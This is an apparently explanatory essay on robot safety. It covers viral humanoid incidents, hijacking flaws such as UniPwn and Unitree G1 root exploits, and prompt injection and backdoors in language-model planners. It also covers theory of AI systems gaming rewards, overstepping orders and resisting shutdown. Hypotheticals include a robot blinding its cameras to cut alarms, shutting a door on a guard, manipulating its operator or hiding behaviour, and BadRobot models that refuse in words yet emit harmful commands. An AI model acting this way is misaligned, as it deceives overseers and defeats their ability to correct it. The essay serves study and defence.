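People read more into a humanoid's movements than into the same movements by another machine. Jonathan Hurst, a cofounder of the robot maker Agility Robotics, says in Ars Technica's *The skeptic's guide to humanoid robots going viral on the Internet* (2026) that a robot arm doing a dance move may simply look cool, while a humanoid doing it invites misleading assumptions. Two videos from 2026 led a large audience to make such assumptions, though neither involved a security robot.

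The first case happened at a Haidilao hot pot restaurant in Cupertino, California. A humanoid robot in an apron was dancing near diners when it began hitting a table, sending chopsticks and condiments flying. According to Fox Business' *Restaurant robot goes haywire, sends tableware flying*, it carried on for another minute while staff struggled to restrain it. The American Bazaar reports that three servers finally pulled it away by a strap on its neck.

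Haidilao told NBC News that the robot's movements were preprogrammed and that it "was not malfunctioning or out of control" (eWeek, *Dancing Robot Goes Haywire at California Restaurant, Sends Plates and Food Flying*). The company said the robot was closer to a table than usual, at a guest's request. An employee told The Mercury News that someone had accidentally switched on a more vigorous dance mode (Ngo, 2026, *Dancing humanoid robot loses control, knocks over tableware at Haidilao*). Both explanations can be true. Even the employee's, which is less flattering to the restaurant, has the robot performing a stored routine, so the best explanation is scripted motion in too small a space.

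It is less certain that the robot's app failed to stop it. Jacobs, in *Watch this restaurant robot malfunction and scatter tableware during live performance*, describes an employee holding the robot while using her phone, apparently to look for the controls. Mediafax reports that she tried the app and it did not work, but its source is the media outlet Nexta, not a witness. The American Bazaar adds that the robot, apparently an AgiBot X2, may have a kill switch that the staff did not know how to use. If the robot received a stop command and kept dancing, a fault made it briefly rogue. But the staff may never have found the right button, in which case they never used the ordinary means of stopping it.

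The second video shows a humanoid robot in Volga Store, an electronics shop in Saratov, Russia. Mint's *Russian store robot video viral* reports that the shop posted the video on Instagram on 31 August. A customer offers the robot his hand, gets no response and pushes it lightly. The robot then punches and kicks towards him and keeps moving as employees step in. Nobody reported an injury. According to Charter97's *Видеохит* (2026), an employee stopped the robot by pressing the power button on its back.

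Mint lists balance recovery among the possible causes. A robot that is pushed has to step quickly and may swing its arms, but balance recovery is unlikely to explain the whole incident, because the robot kicked repeatedly and each kick left it on one leg and less stable. Kiến Thức's *Robot bất ngờ “tung cước” sau khi bị khách đẩy* reports that the robot began playing music as it attacked. Music and martial-arts moves would fit a stored show routine, which somebody could have started remotely.

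Such a routine can hurt people even when no one intends harm. TSN's *В Росії робот влаштував бійку з покупцем* describes a humanoid in a martial-arts show in Urumqi, in western China, that accidentally kicked a child in the stomach, regained its balance and went on performing. Software that matches a robot's movements to a person's can have a similar result. In another viral clip, a Unitree G1 appeared to kick an engineer during a synchronised fight. Global Times' *Unitree responds to Musk-commented G1 robot ‘vicious kick’ video* reports that the blogger who posted the clip blamed a technical delay, and that Unitree said the buyers had written the program themselves.

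The Saratov video may also be an advertisement. Jin (2026) notes in *Робот устроил драку с людьми в российском магазине* that a woman at the counter hardly reacts to the fight. Aktuálně.cz's *Choval se jako opilý. Robot napadl zákazníka, rval se i s personálem* reports that the shop regularly posts comic videos of the robot, including a series in which it goes on a date. In its statement, the shop joked that the robot was undergoing a "restart of emotions" and that the customer had perhaps left with a new iPhone. The fight was most likely staged, but nobody has confirmed this.

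### Outside the training data

Missy Cummings, a robotics professor at George Mason University, told 404 Media that AI decision systems perform well in narrow circumstances but can perform "miserably" as soon as they face situations outside their training data. Security guards and police officers face ambiguous situations every day, and Cummings does not expect robots to handle these soon.

Her argument is based on how such systems learn. Training adjusts a system until its outputs match the right answers on a set of examples. It does much less to determine how the system will respond to an input unlike those examples. The software will usually produce an answer anyway, often without any sign that the answer is unreliable. This is a particular problem in security work because owners want guards mainly for unusual events. A person in a closed car park at two in the morning may be a thief,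 an employee who has lost her keys or someone who is ill. Training data are likely to contain thousands of empty car parks for every such encounter.

Cummings was speaking generally and gave 404 Media no failure rates. Her argument applies reasonably well to the San Antonio trial, since an airport is busy and constantly changing, but not to the restaurant robot, which was playing back a routine and making no decisions.

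Newer models may cope better with unfamiliar conditions. Global Times' *Can humanoid robots move beyond the games?* (2026) reports that more teams in Beijing used fully autonomous robots instead of remote control. When a fallen rival tripped one Tien Kung robot in the 400 metres, it adjusted its posture, stayed on its feet and finished in 38.15 seconds. This is progress in handling disturbances, but the robot was on a known track with a single task. Only one team completed the relay, in which robots had to pass a baton without colliding, according to Global Times' *Games close, China's humanoid robots race on* (2026). Gao Naixiang, an engineer at Unitree, told Yicai Global that the recognition errors and failed grasps seen at the Games are typical of robots in complex real-world settings.

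Cheng Hao of Booster Robotics, whose robots play football, told Global Times that older robots handled perception, planning, decision-making and execution in separate steps. A newer "end-to-end" model turns camera images directly into commands for the joints. This saves time and avoids errors in passing information between steps, but it can make accidents harder to investigate because the model may not label the objects in those images. With separate steps, an engineer can check whether the software labelled a toddler correctly before the robot swerved.

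Training can also produce behaviour that no engineer had in mind. The robot Tien Kung Omni won a 400-metre final with its hands held up near its face. Its engineers had designed a human-style arm swing, but training in simulation rewarded the robot for running well and led to a posture that put less load on its shoulders. Global Times' *Robot's viral 'face-covering' sprint at 2nd World Humanoid Robot Games is 'spontaneous'* (2026) quotes one of the engineers, Han Gang, saying that it "feels that this is more comfortable". Fast arm swings overheat the shoulder joints and use too much energy to sustain over the distance, which is enough to explain this. The posture was harmless, but a patrol robot trained in the same way could develop an unexpected movement that is dangerous near people.

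### Why viral incidents give no accident rate

An accident rate is the number of accidents divided by a measure of exposure, such as the total hours all the robots were running, and viral videos provide neither number.

Viral videos are a poor measure of how many accidents happen, because an incident spreads only if it is filmed and somewhat entertaining. At Arizona State University, a Starship delivery robot abruptly changed direction, ran into an employee and injured her. It began to drive away, then reversed towards her while she was still on the ground. 404 Media learned of the incident from a police report. The company had offered the woman its insurance information and promo codes for its food deliveries.

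Databases built from news coverage have the same problem and can add errors. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents and uses AI to write the summaries. OECD's *Humanoid Robot Attacks Customer in Russian Electronics Store* (2026) classifies the Saratov video as an AI incident and lists the harm as physical injury, although Mint found no reports of injuries. The stated reason is that the robot caused the incident whether it was autonomous or remotely controlled. The monitor appears to have counted the same video again under an unrelated headline, *China Showcases AI-Powered Humanoid Robots for Security and Policing*. That entry describes the event as staged but still classifies it as an incident.

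Exposure, the total time the robots have spent on patrol, is just as hard to establish. It can't be calculated from Proof News's count of deployments, because a deployment can involve one robot for a month or several for years. Without the total hours, the two famous Knightscope accidents don't show whether the robot is dangerous or fairly safe. Two accidents in 10,000 hours of patrols would be one every 5,000 hours, while two in a million hours would be one every 500,000.

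Hangzhou's police reported 647.7 hours for their traffic robots over eight weeks but gave no accident count. Even if there were no accidents in that time, the record would not show that the robots were safe. By a standard statistical rule, after *n* hours without an accident, the true rate could plausibly (at 95% confidence) be as high as 3/*n* per hour, which for Hangzhou is one accident every 216 hours.

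## Robots taken over by outsiders

A robot can work properly and still be outside its owner's control because someone else is commanding it. Qu Shipei, a researcher at the security firm DARKNAVY, demonstrated this in December 2025 with a humanoid made by Unitree. *Robots Can Be Hacked in Minutes, Chinese Cybersecurity Experts Warn* (Qiao, 2025) reports that after about a minute, the light on the robot's head turned from blue to red and it stopped responding to its controller. On Qu's command, it then rushed at a reporter, swinging its fist, which required working motors and balance software.

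A robot's software checks that a command has the right form before carrying it out. A separate step, called authentication, checks that the sender is entitled to give the command. If that step is missing or weak, or if an intruder has the right password, the robot obeys the intruder as it would obey its owner, however good its sensors are.

Many of these attacks give the intruder "root" access, which means unrestricted control of a computer. An intruder with root access to a robot's main computer can usually watch through its cameras, move it and change its software. The robot becomes rogue if the intruder also blocks the owner's usual ways of correcting it.

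Intruders can take over a robot in four main ways. They can exploit a flaw in its wireless or network software, use remote access that the manufacturer kept without telling the owner, feed deceptive input to a language-model planner, or log in with an operator's stolen credentials. Real attacks often combine these methods.

### UniPwn

The best-documented wireless flaw is UniPwn, which the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed on 20 September 2025. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*, it affects Unitree's four-legged Go2 and B2 robots and its G1 and H1 humanoids. To the magazine's knowledge, UniPwn was the first major public exploit of a commercial humanoid.

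The flaw was in the Bluetooth connection that owners use to set up a robot's Wi-Fi. Unitree had built fixed encryption keys into the software, so anyone who knew them could pass as an authorised user. The software also did not check the set-up data for hidden commands, a weakness known as command injection. Together, these weaknesses let anyone within Bluetooth range gain root access to the robot.

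Makris and Finisterre published a demonstration that only restarted the robot. Makris said a real attacker could plant a program that sent out data and stopped the owner from installing new software. Blocking updates would be serious because an owner would normally remove an intruder by updating the software.

A hijacked robot could use its own Bluetooth to attack other Unitree robots nearby without further human help. The researchers called the flaw "wormable", after the computer worms that copy themselves between machines. AHA!'s *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), an advisory from the group that published part of the findings, also says an attack could spread very easily. The US cybersecurity agency CISA was more cautious. In its rating, which appears in the vulnerability database GCVE (2025), CISA recorded only a proof of concept and answered "no" to whether an attacker could automate the attack.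 The two assessments may not conflict, because CISA rated the flaw on its own, while AHA! considered it together with a second flaw that let attackers bypass authentication. TechRadar's *Calm down everyone* points out that the spread would also depend on how owners had configured and updated their robots.

Security researchers usually warn a manufacturer privately and publish once there is a fix. According to AHA!'s timeline, the researchers first contacted Unitree on 14 May 2025, and the company indicated on 20 July that a fix might take years. Unitree stopped replying that month, so the researchers went public. On 29 September the company said on LinkedIn that it had "completed the majority of the fixes" and would send out updates soon. AHA! checked again on 7 October and found that recent updates had not fixed the flaw.

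By then Nottinghamshire Police, a British force, was testing one of the affected models, the Go2. BeyondMachines, a security news site, lists armed sieges among the intended uses. Makris told IEEE Spectrum that the researchers had tried to warn the force before publishing and got no answer. The flaw would be dangerous in a siege, because the police send the robot towards the suspect and an attacker only needs to be close to it. None of these accounts describes an attack on the police robot.

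Unitree has probably blocked the original method of attack on updated G1s. *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity agency, INCIBE, lists software versions up to 1.4.4 for the G1 and 1.1.8 for the Go2 as affected. When another researcher, Olivier Laflamme, attacked later G1 versions in 2026, he needed a key specific to each robot, which suggests that Unitree had replaced the fixed keys.

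The evidence for the other models is weaker. *The Dark Side Of Unitree Robot Dogs* (Posch, 2026) describes Benn Jordan using the same kind of weakness to run commands on a Unitree robot dog through its Wi-Fi password. The dog's software version is unclear, so the robot may have been an old one, or Unitree may never have fixed the flaw.

### The next G1 flaws, and other manufacturers

In August 2026, Laflamme published two new ways to gain root access to the G1 EDU, a separate version of the G1. Хакер's *Баги в роботах Unitree G1 EDU позволяют получить root-права* (2026) reports that he reproduced the flaws on four robots running software versions 1.4.5 to 1.5.2. One attack went through the robot's chat service. The other began over Bluetooth and used a flaw in Unitree's cloud service, which gave a robot's secret key to any customer who asked, without checking that the customer owned the robot.

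Either attack gave an intruder control of the computer that runs the G1's motors, camera and speaker. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) quotes Laflamme as saying that an intruder could switch off collision detection on a machine weighing about 90 pounds (41 kg). He also made one hijacked G1 attack another, but he tested this with only two robots in one room.

Unitree handled this report much better than it handled UniPwn. It fixed the cloud service within about two months and paid Laflamme a bounty. In late August, The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) could not confirm that any software release for the robot itself fixed the flaws. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) reports that a release on 1 September does, though Laflamme has not checked it.

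Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, who founded the robot security company Alias Robotics, told IEEE Spectrum that Unitree appears so often in this research partly because its robots are cheap enough for researchers to buy. A long list of Unitree flaws therefore does not show that its rivals are safer. DARKNAVY took an hour to gain control of a four-legged robot built by DEEP Robotics, the maker of Hangzhou's marathon robots. Qiao found in December 2025 that Unitree had set up a security department that year, while DEEP Robotics and EngineAI, whose T800 walked with police in Shenzhen, had not.

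The problem also predates the current humanoids. IOActive (2026), a security company, reports that in 2017 it found nearly 50 vulnerabilities in robots from makers including UBTECH. Those findings are weak evidence about UBTECH's current Walker S2, but manufacturers have had nine years' warning that their robots could be vulnerable.

Armed forces and security teams use the Vision 60, a four-legged robot from Ghost Robotics, so it is closer to guard work than a G1. INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2026) describes three flaws in version 5.5.0 of the robot's control app. Someone on the robot's internal Wi-Fi network could steer it and watch its cameras without logging in. They could also trigger its emergency stop, which may be all a burglar needs. False safety alerts can likewise halt a robot without anyone taking it over. Another flaw let an intruder disconnect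 the operator and keep them from regaining control. In July, INCIBE knew of no fix.

### Access the manufacturer keeps

K5 customers can learn from their contract that Knightscope monitors and updates their robots. An owner who does not know that a manufacturer has access to a robot cannot limit that access or notice its misuse.

GCVE's *Unitree Go1 Firmware* describes an undocumented backdoor in Unitree's older robot dog, the Go1, that gave the manufacturer, or anyone else with the right key, complete remote control. In a statement published in TechBullion's *Unitree Robotics Responds to Cybersecurity Issues about Go1 Robot*, Unitree called this a vulnerability and said hackers had illegally obtained the management key for a cloud service the robot used. John Moolenaar, who chairs the US House committee on China, called the backdoor "intentional" in Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer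 left backdoor in product* (2025). The backdoor alone does not show what Unitree intended, but even by the company's own account, one key gave access to robots that belonged to other people. Fear of such access has prompted import restrictions.

Yarbo makes outdoor robots that mow lawns and clear snow, and its engineers could connect to them remotely for diagnostics. In 2026, Makris got into the company's systems and, TechSpot reports, could see information from around 11,000 robots and control them remotely. He could restart a robot even after its owner had used the emergency shutdown. According to Information Age, every robot had the same root password, and updates restored it if an owner changed it. One robot ran over a journalist who had agreed to take part in a test.

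In its public reply, Yarbo accepted that the core findings were accurate. Its co-founder Kenneth Kohlmann wrote that some support functions had not given users enough visibility or control. The remote-access program could restart itself, and another program restored deleted files. Kohlmann said the company had intended the file-restoring program to protect important files from accidental deletion. This is plausible, but an owner who found and deleted the remote-access program might still not have got rid of it. Yarbo disabled the connections, reset the passwords and promised that engineers would need the owner's permission in future.

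### Deceiving the planner

Intruders can also attack a robot through a language-model planner, because the planner takes orders in ordinary words. The owner's instructions, a visitor's speech and the text on a sign can all reach the model as language, and it has no fully reliable way to distinguish the instructions it should obey from the rest. An attacker can hide an instruction in that input, which researchers call prompt injection.

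DARKNAVY demonstrated such an attack in late 2025 at GEEKCon, a security event in Shanghai. Slashdot's *Researchers Show Some Robots Can Be Hijacked Just Through Spoken Commands* describes a controlled test in which the researchers took over a commercial humanoid robot by speaking to it. That robot then used a short-range wireless link to take over a second robot that was not connected to any network. Fanatical Futurist (2025) reports that the second takeover happened in under three minutes. On the researchers' order, a robot walked up to a mannequin on the stage and knocked it down.

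The second robot was offline, with no network connection, but its short-range radio was still on, so keeping a robot off the internet does not isolate it. However, Fanatical Futurist identifies the link as near-field communication, the technology used for contactless payments, which works only when devices are very close together. If that is right, the test provides little evidence about spread between robots on different street corners.

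In December, Qu and two colleagues, Xu and Xiao, presented more attacks at the 39th Chaos Communication Congress, a hackers' conference in Hamburg. The abstract of their talk, *Skynet Starter Kit*, describes deceiving the robot's language model with a single spoken or written sentence. heise's *39C3* explains that the G1 uses ChatGPT's language model to turn voice commands into actions, and that the researchers got it to run system commands with root access. The damage was possible both because the model was easy to deceive and because the robot's designers had let it run such commands. If the language model in a Hangzhou traffic robot can only chat with tourists, as the police describe it, the same trick should do no more than make it give odd replies.

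The team also took control of a G1 through its handheld controller's radio link, which had no encryption and very weak authentication. Unitree told them that it could fix this only in the next generation of hardware, so G1s already sold would stay exposed. In another demonstration, a G1 punched a test dummy when it heard a codeword. The researchers had spent two weeks working out how to alter the robot's control software, so this demonstration shows what a G1 can do with altered software but not how quickly a stranger could alter it.

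Deceiving a robot's planner does not always make the robot move. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (Huang, V B and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on these attacks and finds that many tricks that work on chatbots fail on robots. The model may agree to do something harmful but then produce a plan that contains logical errors or calls for functions the robot does not have. To cause harm, the attacker needs a plan that the targeted robot can carry out.

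The review also describes a set of experiments called BadRobot, in which some models refused a harmful request in words but still produced the commands for it. A supervisor listening to the robot would have thought the safeguard had worked. Huang and colleagues also point out that an instruction such as "move forward" is safe in an open space but dangerous near a cliff or a person. A filter that looks for harmful language cannot catch this because the words themselves are harmless.

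An attacker can also tamper with a planner before anyone installs it. In a backdoor attack, the attacker trains the model to behave normally until a particular phrase or sight triggers a harmful sequence of actions. An owner could test such a robot for weeks without using the trigger.

### Stolen credentials

An intruder with an operator's credentials can take over a robot without defeating its authentication. INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2025) reports that researchers recovered Wi-Fi and login credentials from the robot's control app. Anyone with them could gain full control of the robot. In the same version, an attacker could also impersonate the operator's tablet, because the robot did not check which device was sending commands. DARKNAVY's researchers found that they could often work out a G1's remote-access password from its serial number, without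 having to steal it.

Fixing other flaws makes credentials more valuable to attackers. Since Unitree corrected its cloud service, the Bluetooth attack on the G1 EDU works only for someone who already has the robot's key or can get into the account linked to it. This is an improvement because the attacker now has to target a particular owner. But the robot's log may then show an ordinary login by an authorised person, and a security company investigating an assault by its robot could suspect its own employee.

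### Attacks outside tests

Researchers carried out the attacks described so far, mostly on robots they had bought or in staged demonstrations. These attacks prove that takeovers are possible but not that they are common. INCIBE's advisories on the Vision 60 list the flaws as not exploited, and CISA's entry for UniPwn records only a proof of concept.

These entries cover only attacks that somebody recognised and reported. Staff who see a patrol robot ignore its controller will probably suspect a fault and restart it, and an intruder with root access may be able to delete the logs that show the attack. If the intruder only watched through the cameras, staff would have even less reason to investigate.

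Xu Zikai, one of the DARKNAVY researchers, told Qiao that an out-of-control robot had injured a colleague's foot and that a four-legged robot had slammed into children at a Beijing trade fair in August 2025. He did not say that an intruder caused either accident.

### Could one attack turn a whole fleet?

The worry about large-scale harm goes beyond a single hijacked guard. The argument has four premises:

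1. Many robots share the same software.
2. One flaw or one bad update can therefore reach all of them.
3. The robots can exert enough force to hurt people.
4. Their owners cannot stop them in time.

If all four hold, one attacker could injure people in many places at once.

Robots from the same manufacturer often share software. According to GCVE's entry for UniPwn, all Unitree models use software derived from the same original code, and DARKNAVY's researchers say the company has sold more than 50,000 G1s. Few of its robots are guards, though. Lin Yipei, a robotics engineer, told Qiao that about 80% of Unitree's four-legged robots went to research, education and consumers in 2024. Security fleets are much smaller (Hangzhou's has fifteen robots), and different manufacturers supply them, so a flaw in a G1 would not normally affect a K5.

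Whether an attack that exploits one flaw can reach every robot depends on how it travels. Over Bluetooth, it can only move between robots that come close to each other. If a hijacked robot meets *N* others and a fraction *p* of them are vulnerable, it passes the attack to about *N* × *p* robots, and the outbreak grows only if that number is greater than one. A robot that meets four others, of which one in five is vulnerable, infects 0.8 on average, so the outbreak soon dies out. An outbreak could grow among dozens of identical robots in one warehouse, because they would share the flaw and be close together. AHA! describes an attacker walking a hijacked robot towards others, which would increase *N*.

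An attack through the manufacturer's cloud has no such limit, and the premise is much stronger here. Makris reached around 11,000 Yarbo robots, and Qu and colleagues say their planner attack, combined with a flaw in Unitree's cloud service, gave complete control of any Unitree robot connected to the internet. Central control also helps defenders. Unitree fixed the flaw in its cloud service for every G1 EDU at once, without waiting for owners to install anything.

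A bad update could also reach many robots. *CVE-2026-1442*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, describes a flaw that would make Unitree robots accept update files altered by an outsider. The flaw appeared to affect all the company's products in February 2026. But according to the entry, there was no publicly documented way to insert such a file without the owner's knowledge. An attacker would still have to break into the company's delivery system or trick each owner separately.

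Robots vary in how much force they can exert. A 190 kg K5 at its top speed has about two and a half times the kinetic energy of a 75 kg person walking at the same pace. A G1 is lighter, but it can punch. Hijacking can remove the limits, such as collision detection, that normally make a robot's strength tolerable around people. Still, most people can walk away from a K5 or shut a door on it. The people at greatest risk are those who cannot move quickly, are in a crowd, or trust the robot enough to let it come close.

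The last premise covers two different attacks. In a sudden attack, robots strike whoever is nearest, and the harm is over in minutes, so battery life and the manufacturer's ability to send out a fix the next day don't matter. The owner needs a stop control that works even when an intruder has root access, and the Vision 60 and Yarbo cases show that owners cannot assume they have one.

It is not credible that hijackers could hold a city for days with an army of current robots, because they would have to keep the machines running while the owners tried to get them back. Batteries run down, and staff can lock the charging room. Humanoids fall, as they often did at the Beijing games, and one with a broken leg stays where it is until a person repairs it. Police can also fence off a street. A remote hijacker cannot overcome these problems without people on the spot.

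Some of these limits are shrinking. The Walker S2 changes its own batteries, so a hijacked one could keep running as long as it could reach charged packs. Its owner could still lock the packs away or cut power to the charging station, but only if someone thought to do so in time. Unitree's H2-X can kick in a car door, so a closed door is less of an obstacle than it was for earlier robots. Finding software flaws is also getting easier. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that Anthropic's Claude models found 11 of 21 known historical bugs when pointed at software without hints.

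Software repairs are not keeping up with known flaws. On 2 December 2026 the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the DEF CON hackers' conference, launched a database of publicly disclosed flaws. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that 167 of the 255 records specific to robots described flaws that an attacker could use over a network without logging in or relying on any action by the user. Only 127 of the 255 (about 50%) had confirmed evidence of a fix, compared with 90% of the records for AI software. Some of the other robot flaws may have been fixed without public notice, and the database counts flaws rather than robots in use.

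Owners can partly protect themselves. Mayoral-Vilches advises connecting Unitree robots only to isolated Wi-Fi networks and turning off Bluetooth. That is easy in a laboratory, but a patrol robot has to send alerts and pictures to someone, and its owner cannot call it back if nobody can reach it from outside.

For the next few years, large-scale spying through hijacked robots is more likely than large-scale violence. The owner already provides all the strength, battery power and repairs that spying requires, and has no reason to stop a robot that is still doing its rounds.

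## Why a robot might exceed its orders or resist shutdown

A robot can also act outside its owner's control without a malfunction or an intruder, because its software picks a method or goal that the owner never authorised. Theorists argue that a machine may follow its objective more literally than its owner meant, and that a machine with almost any objective has a reason to keep itself running.

### Objectives taken too literally

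Robert Sheckley's 1953 short story *Watchbird* describes flying machines built to prevent murder. A watchbird detects the brain waves and gland secretions of someone about to kill, and knocks the person down with an electric shock. Some killers don't give off these signs, so a bird that relied on the signs alone would stop only about 70% of murders. The manufacturers add learning circuits so that each bird can learn new signs of murder and share them with all the others.

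The engineers have defined murder, roughly, as violence by one living organism that stops the functions of another. At first the birds stop a robber and a hired gunman. Then they knock out a slaughterhouse worker, break up an execution and drive a surgeon away from the operating table, so the patient dies. Soon they guard flies, potatoes and car engines, and kill farmers who try to bring in the harvest. The resulting famine does not trigger the birds, because their definition covers only acts, and letting people starve is an omission.

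A watchbird protects cattle because they are living organisms and its definition of murder never excluded them, so no part of the machine has failed. Macintyre, an engineer, says the makers should have qualified the conditions. His employer, Gelsen, answers that they would first have to know exactly what murder is. Defining murder is the main difficulty, because people recognise it partly by judgement that they cannot write down in full.

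A patrol robot could go wrong in the same way with a more ordinary objective. Suppose an owner wants fewer break-ins but has the robot's planner trained with a reward for fewer intruder alarms, since nobody can count the break-ins that the robot misses. On a site with ten alarms a night, careful patrolling might deter a few people and reduce the number to seven. If the alarms come from the robot's own cameras, parking it with the cameras facing a wall would reduce the number to zero. Blocking the staff entrance might also score well. The owner assumed that the robot would keep looking and let employees in, but neither is part of the reward. More capable software makes this worse because it finds more of the options that the reward allows.

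If the parked robot turns round when its operator orders it to, it has overreached but is not rogue. The watchbirds go further and resist shutdown. When one manufacturer starts switching its birds off, the other birds conclude that they are living organisms too and that switching them off is murder. They stop coming back for their weekly maintenance, and one of them knocks out an engineer who tries to turn it off. Gelsen protests that the birds have no sense of self-preservation, but they don't need one to resist, because the rule against murder that they apply to potatoes now covers them as well.

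Sheckley's birds resist shutdown because their goal happens to include protecting themselves. The theory of shutdown resistance predicts that a robot could resist even if its goal had nothing to do with its own survival.

### The argument for shutdown resistance

The best-known early argument that AI systems would protect themselves is in *The Basic AI Drives*, by the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro (2008). He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that are present "unless explicitly counteracted", and that self-protection is one of them. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, quotes a shorter version from the computer scientist Stuart Russell: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

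For a guard robot, the argument runs:

1. The robot picks its actions by their expected effect on a goal.
2. Being off would prevent it from achieving that goal.
3. It can foresee a shutdown and affect whether it happens.
4. Nothing in its goal favours permitting the shutdown.

A robot will tend to prevent its own shutdown whenever doing so helps its task more than it hurts it. Suppose a robot has orders to search twenty rooms and has finished twelve when a guard comes to switch it off. Eight rooms will stay unsearched if it lets him, but it can finish the search if it shuts the door on him.

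A robot does not need consciousness or a wish to live to do any of this. It could be indifferent to its own existence and still keep itself running, for the same reason it keeps its battery charged. Thornley points out that a machine only has to act as if it knew about the switch and wanted to reach the goal. For example, MuZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind, acts as if it wants to checkmate its opponent.

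Many security robots do not fit the first premise. Hangzhou's traffic robots, for example, give three reminders and file a record whether or not this changes how people cycle. Even a language-model planner may not fit the premise well. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) concedes that nothing in the transformer, the design behind today's language models, obviously corresponds to a rule such as maximising expected utility. However, the argument does not require perfect maximising. Thornley proves his results for a wider class of agents, whose preferences only have to be consistent in certain ways. Customers pay for planners that reliably finish jobs despite obstacles, and such planners have to favour steps that lead to finishing them.

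The second premise is false for some goals. The robot that scores points for having few alarms from its own cameras would get a perfect score while switched off. If the goal is for somebody to guard the site, a replacement robot would serve just as well. In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer (2026) discusses deliberately making the premise false by giving an AI the primary goal of being turned off. He also warns that the AI might pursue this goal by destructive means, or first release other powerful AI systems to make sure it stays off. For example, a guard robot with this goal might frighten a visitor if that were the quickest way to get switched off.

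Most useful robot jobs take time, and a shutdown interrupts them. Under one of Thornley's theorems, the more patient an agent is, meaning the more weight it gives to later results, the more it will sacrifice now to prevent or cause a shutdown later. A robot that gave no weight to anything beyond the next second would have no reason to protect its off switch, but it would also be unable to plan a patrol.

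Engineers have the most influence over the third premise. Thornley is fairly confident that MuZero does not know that people could shut it down, and that it could not stop them even if it did know. A K5 has no arms, so it cannot hold a door shut. If a stop button cuts power to the motors without going through the planner, the planner cannot prevent the stop. But a language model's training text includes a great deal about off switches, and a robot can avoid shutdown without touching one. It could drive to a part of the site where the mobile connection drops, persuade the operator not to press the button, or hide behaviour that would prompt the operator to press it. Whether the premise holds therefore depends on the robot, and the owner can check much of this in advance.

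### Would the robot's goal favour permitting shutdown?

The fourth premise is the most disputed. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the philosopher Thorstad (2026) objects that an agent may have many goals, including respect for what people want, so staying on may serve one goal but conflict with the goals taken together. He gives the example of his dog, which picks up something disgusting on a walk and drops it when told to. The dog prefers eating the thing to not eating it, but once told to drop it, the dog prefers not to eat it.

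A request to shut down could give a robot two reasons to comply. The request is evidence that carrying on would do harm, because people seldom switch a robot off without a reason. For example, a guard who comes to switch off a robot after it has patrolled twelve rooms may know that there is a gas leak in the thirteenth. And if the robot's goals include respecting people's wishes, disobeying the request is itself a bad outcome.

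A robot has to be trained to respect its orders and accept shutdown, and that training may fail. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, lists four reasons. The trainers may reward the wrong thing, the agent may learn the wrong lesson from the right rewards, nobody can yet check which lesson it learned, and it might start working against its trainers partway through training. "Resisting shutdown" is also hard to define, because a robot that manipulates its operator to avoid an early shutdown is resisting, but a robot can also avoid one by doing good work, which doesn't count as resistance.

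Some researchers have tried to show mathematically that most goals would lead an agent to resist shutdown. Thorstad examines a theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, who assume that an agent is equally likely to learn any goal that fits its training. In a new situation, shutting down leads to a single state the agent cannot leave, while staying on leaves many states it can return to. Swapping which state earns the reward therefore turns any goal that favours shutting down into many that favour staying on.

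Thorstad finds the assumption implausible. Someone who has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes will probably not steal an albino snake, even if no lesson mentioned one. Current models also apply much of what they learn to new cases. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) raises a similar objection to a related set of theorems, arguing that what would happen under most rearrangements of an agent's values is little evidence of how that agent will behave. Both objections are sound, because counting possible goals cannot replace evidence about which goals training produces.

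Thorstad, though, argues mainly against the claim that AI could cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, because nobody could switch it off. Such a catastrophe would set back many goals, which gives an agent a reason to stop. This is less reassuring about a guard robot, because holding an innocent person for ten minutes after an order to let go would set back few of its goals. Giving stop requests slightly too little weight would be enough to make the robot do this.

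The argument therefore supports the claim that a robot would tend to resist shutdown if it had a capable planner, a long task, some influence over its own shutdown and no reliable training to accept being shut down. No published account establishes that a security robot in service meets all four conditions, although some language models have resisted shutdown in experiments, as Thorstad accepts.

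### Corrigibility

If the fourth premise is the weak point, the obvious remedy is to design the robot to favour allowing shutdown. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) named this property in *Corrigibility*, calling an AI system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention, despite default incentives to resist.

"Corrigibility" defines a corrigible system as one that tolerates or helps with attempts to alter it or turn it off, and does not manipulate or deceive its programmers. Such a system also tends to repair safety measures that break, and it preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it changes. A corrigible patrol robot would report a jammed emergency stop before finishing its round.

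Simply adding a reward for shutting down when someone presses the button does not work well, because the right size of reward is hard to set. If shutting down brings more reward than working, the robot has a reason to get the button pressed. If it brings less, the robot has a reason to keep people away from the button. Soares and colleagues looked for ways to make the two rewards equal. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) write in *The Off-Switch Game* that the best result was a robot that is indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off. Such a robot has no reason to sabotage the button or to repair it. Soares and colleagues found that no proposal met all their requirements, and called the problem "wide-open".

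### The off-switch game

In another approach, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modeled a robot that aims to do whatever is best for its human supervisor but is uncertain what that is. If the supervisor switches it off, that is evidence that it was about to do something bad for her.

The robot moves first. It can act at once and bypass the supervisor, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the supervisor either allows the action or switches the robot off.

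Suppose a guard robot is deciding whether to detain a suspect. (The numbers are invented.) Detaining the right person is worth +10 to the supervisor, and detaining an innocent one is worth −20. The robot puts the probability that this is the right person at 0.8. Its options have these expected values:

- Acting alone: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4
- Switching itself off: 0
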